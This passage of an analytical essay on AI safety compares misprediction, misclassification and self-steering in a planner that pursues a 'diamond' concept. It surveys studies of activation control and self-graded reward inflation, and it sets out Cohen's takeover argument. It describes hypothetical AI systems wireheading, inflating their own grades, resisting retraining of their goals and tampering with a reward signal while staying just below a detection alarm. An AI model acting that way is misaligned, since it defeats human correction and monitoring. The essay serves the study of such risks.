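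Aoki and colleagues made 120 such comparisons, across four Llama and Qwen models, three probes and five layers. Half used the probe's reading, and half used the model's own answer to a question such as whether the sentence was positive. After a correction for the number of tests, 45 of the differences were statistically significant in the expected direction, including 19 for Qwen3-8B and only 6 for Qwen3-32B. Every effect was small, with d below 0.5. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models lack reliable control, which is fair, but 45 significant results are far more than chance would produce.

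Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, tested the objection more directly by adding a second model. One model wrote the sentences, and the score came from the activations of another model as it processed them. A model with some inner access to its own activations should be able to move its own score more than another equally skilled model could.

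The score combined 42 measures of the activations, most of them chosen to be hard to guess from the text. A span of 100 points covers nearly the whole range that ordinary sentences produce. The researchers ran matching sessions with random scores and subtracted any movement that also occurred in those. Gemma-4-31B moved its own score by 24 points in the requested direction, and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. But both moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so they had probably learned from the feedback which sentences moved the score as requested.

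The researchers then tested ten models, inserting the same sentence as the reply at every turn. Three still showed some control.

| Model | Writes its own sentences (movement in the requested direction) | Fixed sentence (gap between "raise" and "lower") |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 24 points | 0.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 11 points | 1.8 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Not tested | 1.1 points |
| Other models | Within 1 point of zero | Within 0.2 points of zero |

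The right-hand column combines movement in both directions, so a gap of 1.8 could mean that Qwen3.5-27B moved its score by 0.9 each way. That shift is tiny, though it appeared within a few turns and lasted. Gemma was the best of the five models at choosing sentences but had almost no control without them, so these look like two different skills.

A planner can steer itself without the rarer skill. If engineers reward a planner that reasons in writing for how strongly its "diamond" concept responds, it could learn to write vivid sentences about diamonds, much as Gemma learned which sentences scored well. This would work even if an outsider could have written the same sentences, so the 24 points are more worrying than the 0.4 for this kind of planner.

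### Told to think about aquariums

In a simpler experiment, the prompt includes the name of the concept. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked nine Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In other trials, he told them not to think about the word. He measured how closely the activations pointed in a direction associated with aquariums, compared with the directions for other words.

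In every model, the "aquariums" direction was stronger after "think" than after "don't think". Both prompts contain the word, so its presence alone can't explain the difference. In most models, the direction stayed above the comparison level even after "don't think". Other sentences that mentioned the word, such as "I often think about aquariums" and its negation, produced a much smaller difference or none. In some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, the extra activation faded by the last layer, so it had essentially no effect on what the model wrote.

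Lindsey also replaced the command with an incentive, telling Opus 4.1 that it would be rewarded if it thought about aquariums. The results were very similar. This is a small step towards a motive, because the prompt no longer contains a command. But it still specifies the concept and the reward for thinking about it.

*Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* found a weaker form of the same effect, and *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* found the effect in all 14 open models it tested, which ranged from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. The gap between "think" and "don't think" showed no clear trend with model size. Even the smallest model showed the gap, which suggests a simple explanation that Lindsey had also considered. The instruction may mark the coming words as deserving attention, which wouldn't require the model to monitor itself.

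Newer models don't clearly control their activations better than older ones. Among the Claude models Lindsey tested, the older ones typically had larger gaps. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* (Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newest model scored lowest in five of seven families, and that the small and fairly old Llama 3.1 8B scored highest. The researchers doubt that newer models have less control, and suspect that the models' "thinking" has moved somewhere the test doesn't measure. But in the fixed-sentence neurofeedback test, two newer Qwen models showed control that two older ones lacked. The tests measure different things, so their results don't yet establish a trend.

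Anthropic has since described a set of patterns inside Claude, each linked to a word, that can be active when Claude isn't writing that word. According to Baldelli and colleagues, Anthropic's study also found that models can change these patterns when instructed to. The replication with 14 models used instructions from that study, but those instructions gave the models no more control over ordinary activations than "think" and "don't think" did.

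A reader of *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* objected that a model might only be keeping track of its task. If the user has asked it to think about bread, bread is relevant to the conversation, and the activations may just record that. This is a good objection to calling the result self-control, but it does less to ease the concern about self-steering. A planner that ranks its options by the "bread" activation would get the same score whether the activation meant "I am imagining bread" or "bread is my current topic", so it might raise its score by repeatedly reminding itself of its goal.

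### When a model sets its own reward

In all of these experiments, somebody asked for the change. Whether a system would raise its own score without being asked depends on what its training rewards. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested this with written grades.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds under each of three conditions:

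- **Control:** the model only answers, and an outside measure of accuracy sets its reward.
- **Honest:** the model answers and then grades its answer from 0 to 1, but accuracy still sets the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model answers and grades itself in the same way, and the grade is the reward.

A short proof shows why the last condition encourages a model to inflate its grade. Suppose honest work earns at most 0.8 per round, and writing the top grade always earns 1. A model that works honestly for one round and inflates its grade ever after ends up at least 0.2 behind one that inflates from the start. This holds however much the model values future rewards, so honest work is never the better choice.

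Africa and Ting define inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation reached about 0.92 under Selfgrade, compared with about 0.55 under Honest. Llama's reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with roughly 0.20 under Control. For film reviews, inflation under Selfgrade was only about 0.20. Under Honest, it was close to zero or negative for both film reviews and arithmetic.

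The fair comparison is between Selfgrade and Honest, because both ask for a grade in the same words. By that comparison, about 0.37 of the inflation for summaries comes from the reward. The remaining 0.55 is harder to interpret. The researchers call it overconfidence, but they measured accuracy by how many words a summary shared with a reference summary, and a good summary can use quite different words. A model that gave a decent summary 0.7 might look very overconfident on this measure.

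The Selfgrade condition also didn't reward correct answers, which makes Llama's low accuracy less surprising. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so inflation doesn't always stop a model from doing the task. Neither model had to plan to cheat, because whenever a model happened to write a higher grade, the training made higher grades more likely.

Inflating a written grade is much easier than steering an activation. A model can write "1.0" after any answer, but it can't directly set the activation of its "good summary" concept. The experiment also didn't measure that activation, so Llama could have represented its summary as poor and still given it top marks. The study is therefore evidence that training that rewards a system for its own verdict can corrupt the verdict, but it doesn't show that the same would happen with an internal concept.

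Work cited by Baldelli and colleagues indicates that training against a reading of a network's activations can change the reading without changing the behaviour it was meant to measure.

### The experiment that would connect them

None of these studies gives a planner the choice between a better outcome and a higher activation of its own goal concept. The neurofeedback and aquarium experiments measure the models' activations, but the models aren't pursuing anything outside the conversation. Africa and Ting's models have a real task they could neglect, but they control a written number rather than an activation. The Sokoban network makes plans, but the researchers, not the network, changed its activations.

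A direct test could use a small planner with a known "diamond" concept, trained to seek a high activation of that concept (Design 2). It could choose between getting diamonds and doing something useless that also activates the concept, such as dwelling on a remembered pile of diamonds. It would not be told about activations or instructed to raise them. Researchers would save a copy of the concept before this training and compare y(a) with c(M(a)) for the options the planner chose. If the gap grew during training while the number of diamonds stalled or fell, the planner would be steering its own activations. Comparing it with an otherwise identical planner that scored predicted outcomes with the saved copy (Design 1) would show whether the scoring method was responsible.

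Prompted control is a poor substitute for this test, because a model that changes its activations when told to think about aquariums may never do so unprompted. The neurofeedback results are a slightly better substitute, because the two Qwen models moved their scores just as much without an explanation of how the score worked. However, the prompt still told them to raise or lower it.

A trained planner might control its activations better than a language model can within a conversation. Ji-An and colleagues note that people and animals have learned to control single neurons, usually over hours or days, which is long enough for lasting changes in the brain. The language models they tested had one prompt to learn from, and the models' weights stayed fixed. Training under Byrnes's scheme would adjust the AI's weights repeatedly.

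## How the risks differ and why one repair does not cover all three

Even a planner that learned to control its activations well might do nothing worse than stop fetching diamonds. How dangerous an error is depends on whether it hurts the planner, whether anyone notices it when the planner acts, how it changes as the planner becomes more capable, and how bad the result can be. The table gives the usual answers. Its last column describes a planner that ranks its options by the activation they produce (Design 2).

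| | Misprediction | Misclassification | Self-steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the planner lose by its own standard? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the failure show when the planner acts? | Usually, because the result differs from the forecast | Only to someone who judges the result independently | Only to someone who checks the world instead of the activation |
| What does greater capability do? | Fewer errors, but bolder plans | Easier access to outcomes the concept overrates | Easier control of the activation, and of anyone who might lower it |
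| What is the worst case? | One irreversible mistake | Competent pursuit of the wrong thing on a large scale | A struggle with people over the activation |

### Misprediction usually looks like incompetence

A planner that expects diamonds and digs up clay has failed by its own standard, so it may have the hill surveyed before digging. This doesn't apply to a planner that only wants a good forecast, because an empty hill is no loss to it.

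People can usually detect the failure by comparing the forecast with what the mine produces. But a new mine's shortfall might not be clear for ten years, and if the model wrongly rates a plan as poor, nobody tries it and discovers the error.

A planner with a better world model should make fewer mistakes about any given plan, but a more capable planner also attempts bigger plans. If an upgrade cuts the chance of a serious mistake from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, but the average cost of such a mistake rises from $10,000 to $1 million, the expected damage per plan rises from $100 to $1,000.

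An incompetent planner can also cause harm when a single act is enough. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. It uses the example to warn about agents that value the state of the world as their model describes it. Such agents have little reason to wirehead, but a bad model can make them fail in much simpler ways.

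### Misclassification usually looks like success

If a planner's concept of diamonds includes coated glass, then when it gets the glass, its forecast comes true and its concept score is high. It would report the glass to its designers as diamonds without intending to deceive them. By contrast, a planner whose concept is "stones the designers would accept" scores lower if they reject the glass, so it has some reason to avoid the mistake.

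Somebody has to test the stones to find the problem. Crude errors, like a safe full of gravel, are the least worrying because anyone would notice them and engineers can correct them early.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, acknowledge that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a badly specified objective have been benign, and that designers can typically correct them by changing the objective. They argue that once capabilities are advanced enough, pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe. People who can still change the objective may be able to stop in time. Greater capability can also improve the concept itself, as it did for Gao's larger reward models, so the risk depends largely on whether the concept improves as fast as the search.

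At worst, the planner keeps succeeding, building more workshops, buying up sand and energy, and treating engineers who want to retrain it as an obstacle. But if its concept is only slightly wrong, good plans may just look a little better than they are, as in the thousand-plan example.

### Is a self-steering system harmless?

A Design 2 planner loses nothing by its own ranking when it raises its activation directly. It may not have to tamper with anything to do so. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that an agent may prefer situations in which a faulty sensor happens to report the maximum reward. The planner's designers would soon notice that no diamonds were arriving, unless the planner foresaw this and kept delivering a few. Researchers disagree about whether the designers would then face anything worse than an idle machine.

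The term "wireheading" comes from experiments that make a wireheaded AI seem likely to be idle. In the 1950s, according to The Conversation's *Drugs, robots and the pursuit of pleasure*, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats stimulate themselves with a lever. The rats pulled it about once every two seconds and ignored everything else, and an AI that behaved this way would pose little threat to anyone.

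*The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* reports a joking tweet in which the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach claimed that no superintelligent AI would bother with a task harder than hacking its own reward. The paper argues that an AI clever enough to kill everyone to make paperclips could more easily bribe somebody to change its source code, or fire gamma rays at its memory until its score reached the maximum.

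But a high activation may be easier to reach than to keep. *What is wireheading* describes wireheading as benign if the AI then stops doing anything, but as a problem if a powerful AI acts to prevent people from interrupting it.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau studied an agent that has a delusion box and can be interrupted. In their simplest case, the environment can replace the agent's program with a "simpleton" that always sets the box to report a reward of 0. As long as the agent keeps its own program, it can set the box to report 1 at every step. The best reward-seeking agent therefore maximizes reward by keeping its program intact, and it behaves exactly like an agent built only to survive.

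Comparing a reward-seeking agent to a drug user is misleading because the box can fake the reward and still pass on everything else the agent observes, so the agent can still reason and watch for threats. Agents that seek a particular goal or correct predictions have to replace all their observations, which blinds them. A goal-seeking agent might therefore try to make itself safe before using the box, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

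Ring and Orseau argue that in some environments an agent that wants to survive would stop exploring and settle into very simple behaviour, so it wouldn't have to attack anyone. Their equivalence also covers a special case, in which there are only two possible programs and the agent already knows how its environment works. The equivalence makes self-protection plausible but doesn't show what form it would take.

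### The camera and the fortress

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, go further and argue that no observation can prove to an agent that its reward stands for anything beyond the reward. An article about the paper in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, explains this with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. An agent sees the number through a camera and tries to maximize it.

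The agent's past rewards have all matched both the number on the box and the number in the camera's view. To find out which one determines its reward, the agent puts a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It gets the reward on the paper, so from then on it tries to control what is in the camera's view. Its goal is to keep a 1 there forever, and more energy can always make the camera slightly safer from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference. The article concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent would compete with people for all usable energy and win.

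Cohen defends the argument in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* and discusses how each of its six assumptions might fail.

| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | It may not ask where its reward comes from if it isn't trying to get any |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | A pessimistic agent or a quantilizer may not |
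| It isn't strongly biased against the idea that its goal is the camera's reading | An agent that has only ever seen chess boards may be |
| Testing the two ideas costs it little | A short-sighted agent has less time in which to recover the cost |
| If nobody can show in theory that a feat is impossible, an agent with enough options can probably do it | Designers might seal the agent and its operator in a room during each task |
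| An advanced agent beats a weaker one whenever winning is possible | Cohen sees almost no room for an exception |

Cohen gives each way of avoiding disaster what he considers a generous probability. The probabilities add up to 61%, which leaves at least 39% for catastrophe. Only 10 of the 61 percentage points come from the assumptions failing, and most of the rest come from governments or other groups preventing people from deploying such agents. The numbers are one person's guesses, so the assumptions are more useful than the total.

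Critics question what such an agent would be trying to achieve. A commenter under the essay accepted that it would probably form hypotheses as well as a person does, but compared it to a monk who knows that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation. The monk refuses the drug because it would lead him away from what he cares about, and an agent might likewise know where its reward comes from and not pursue it. Cohen's counterexample is an agent that must learn one unfamiliar video game after another, given 50 attempts at each. It can only do well by finding out what earns reward and then pursuing that. Another commenter answered that a player can learn from the score what counts as winning and still not want points gained by cheating.

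The critics seem to be right that learning from a reward isn't the same as wanting it. But that doesn't reduce the risk in Design 2, because its programmers made it maximize the activation itself. One of the critics also expects a capable AI to take control of its reward button even if it doesn't want the reward, to stop further training from changing its values.

Another objection is that the planner has an even easier option than building a fortress. It could alter its own beliefs until it was certain that nobody would ever interrupt it. Whether this would satisfy the planner depends on which quantity it sums.

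Suppose a planner can hold its concept's activation at 10 a day, starting now, and predicts that engineers will switch it off after 30 days, for a total of 300. Or it could spend 20 days trying to gain control of its power supply, with a 50% chance of then holding 10 a day for 10,000 days, for an expected total of 50,000. A planner that counts its whole future takes the gamble. Changing its own beliefs wouldn't help it, because it predicts now that the engineers would still switch it off on day 30. A planner that looks only ten days ahead compares 100 with 0 and doesn't try to gain control of the power supply.

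The harmless view therefore seems right about systems that optimize only their near-term activation, but wrong about systems that plan to keep it high and can do so. The experiments with language models can't settle this, because none of them gave a model a future activation to protect.

Some people hope to build the harmless kind on purpose. *Wireheading as containment* proposes using the tendency to wirehead to contain an AI, though its author admits that a hardware problem may make the mechanism unworkable. Designers could also give a planner an off-switch and make it plan as though nobody would ever press the switch, so it has no reason to guard it. Cohen's essay objects that the planner might already have set up other machines to protect its signal, which would keep running after somebody switched the planner off.

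### What each repair does to each error

The table shows how the main repairs affect the diamond planner. "Helps" means a repair makes the error rarer or less harmful without eliminating it.

| Repair | Misprediction | Misclassification | Self-steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the world model on more data | Helps: forecasts improve where the new data apply | May worsen: the planner gets better at making things its concept overrates | May worsen: the planner gets better at predicting what raises its activation |
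| Look only a short way ahead | Helps: errors have fewer steps in which to build up | Does nothing: glass scores as well tomorrow as next year | Helps: the planner has little reason to guard its activation for years |
| Penalize uncertain forecasts | Helps: the hill loses points if the models disagree about it | May worsen: a workshop's output is easier to predict than a dig's | May worsen: a photograph over the camera has a very predictable effect |
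| Quantilize over ordinary plans | Helps: the planner picks overrated digs less often | Helps: fakes stay fairly rare if people rarely make them | Helps: so does tampering, but the limit doesn't cover thoughts |
| Retrain the concept on its mistakes | Does nothing: the forecast for the hill is still wrong | Helps: the concept rejects fakes that people have found and labelled | May worsen: without the glass, direct activation may be the cheapest high score |
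| Penalize unfamiliar outcomes | Does nothing: the hill's predicted result is a familiar pile of diamonds | Helps: some fakes look odd, but so do some good new outcomes | Helps: extreme activations look odd, but the planner can stay just below them |
| Ask people before important plans | Helps: a geologist may know there is only clay | Helps: a jeweller can reject the glass | Helps: people can forbid covering the camera, but they can't see a daydream |
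| Use present-concept evaluation | Does nothing: the concept still scores a false forecast | May worsen: the planner has a reason to protect a faulty concept | Helps: raising the activation later gains nothing |
| Plan for the worst plausible case | Helps: a model in which the hill is empty counts against digging | Helps: the planner avoids untried kinds of disaster | Helps: rigging a sensor stays suspicious until somebody does it |

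Three of the repairs limit the damage from all three errors but correct none of them. The quantilizer still scores glass as diamond, and its protection depends on knowing what ordinary people do. Cohen's essay points out that a model trained to imitate people will be uncertain in unfamiliar situations and will give many odd actions a noticeable probability. In the earlier example, a 0.01-quantilizer set up the glass workshop at most once in 1,000 decisions. If an uncertain imitation model gives that plan a probability of 1 in 500, the limit rises to one decision in five.

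A pessimistic planner may avoid good plans just because they are new. Asking people is only as reliable as their judgement, and it gives a self-steering planner a reason to choose plans that look harmless.

Making the concept simpler by leaving out whatever is hard to specify usually doesn't rule out reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues show this in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, both for leaving terms out and for ignoring fine distinctions.

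The entry for present-concept evaluation and self-steering also has exceptions. It holds only if the concept is applied solely to predicted outcomes, and those outcomes describe what is in the safe, not what the camera will show. *Superintelligence and wireheading* warns that even an agent that values the real state of the world may wirehead if parts of its algorithm become far more capable while the agent as a whole does not. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013), Yampolskiy concluded that the problem was unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain capability.

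### When one repair makes another error worse

Suppose the "diamond" concept gives both real diamonds and good coated glass a score of 10. Diamonds from the dealer cost 8, for a net gain of 2. A batch of glass costs 1, but the world model contains little information about coatings, so the planner finds only recipes with a 20% chance of working. Making glass in the workshop has an expected gain of 10 × 0.2 − 1 = 1, so the planner buys diamonds from the dealer.

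The engineers then train the world model on manufacturing data. It correctly predicts that a new recipe will work 90% of the time, which raises the workshop's expected gain to 8. The planner switches to glass, which its earlier, less accurate forecasts had kept it from choosing. Every forecast is now accurate, but each round is worth −1 to the designers instead of 2, because they pay for worthless stones.

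A better world model doesn't always backfire like this. In the thousand-plan example, it improved the winning plan. The danger is greatest when new knowledge gives the planner more new fakes than good plans.

Now the engineers plan to retrain the concept so that it rejects glass. With present-concept evaluation, the planner judges that future by the concept it has today. If it allows the retraining, it will go back to the dealer and gain 2 a month, or 24 over a year. If it can give up 5 to block the retraining, it expects 12 × 8 − 5 = 91. The designers would value the first outcome at 24 and the second at −17. The method has worked as intended, because the planner hasn't deceived itself, but the planner now has a reason to resist the correction. It can act on that reason only if it looks months ahead and has some way to interfere. The agent in the rocks-and-diamonds experiment avoided the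 problem by following whichever rule was current.

If wireheading is harmless, preventing self-steering has a further drawback. A planner with a faulty concept might have raised its own activation and sat idle, but once engineers prevent that, it goes out and makes glass instead. This is a reason to repair the concept before relying on present-concept evaluation, or at least to make sure that people can still change the concept afterwards.

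### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Engineers who open the safe and find glass can't tell from the stones what went wrong. The dealer may have cheated a planner that expected diamonds. The planner may have made the glass deliberately because its concept of a diamond includes it. Or the planner may have taped a photograph over its camera, after which the contents of the safe no longer affected its plans.

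Suppose the planner made the glass deliberately, but the engineers blame its forecasts. They spend months collecting records of furnaces, coatings and stones, and the world model's average error falls by half. But the planner had already predicted that it would get glass, and its concept still gives glass a score of 10, so the new data just help the workshop waste fewer batches when making it. New data would be part of the fix only if the model couldn't represent what a stone is made of. If the engineers had first shown the saved copy of the concept an accurate description of the glass, its strong response would have indicated that the fault was in the concept.

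Retraining the concept to fix a bad prediction can also do lasting damage. After the planner digs up clay, the engineers might label the prediction that led it to the hill "not diamond" and retrain the concept on it. But that prediction described a safe full of real diamonds, so the concept would learn to reject what the designers want, and the world model would still make the same false prediction about the hill.

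With self-steering, engineers might see only that the activation is too high, and train the planner to keep it within the normal range. Cohen's essay describes a similar case, in which designers never give a reward above 0.9 and treat any prediction of a higher one as a sign of tampering. An agent that learns to avoid that alarm can still tamper and take as much reward as it can without setting it off. Similarly, a diamond planner with an alarm set at 12 could hold its activation at 11.9, and the engineers would see a normal reading even though there were no diamonds in the safe.
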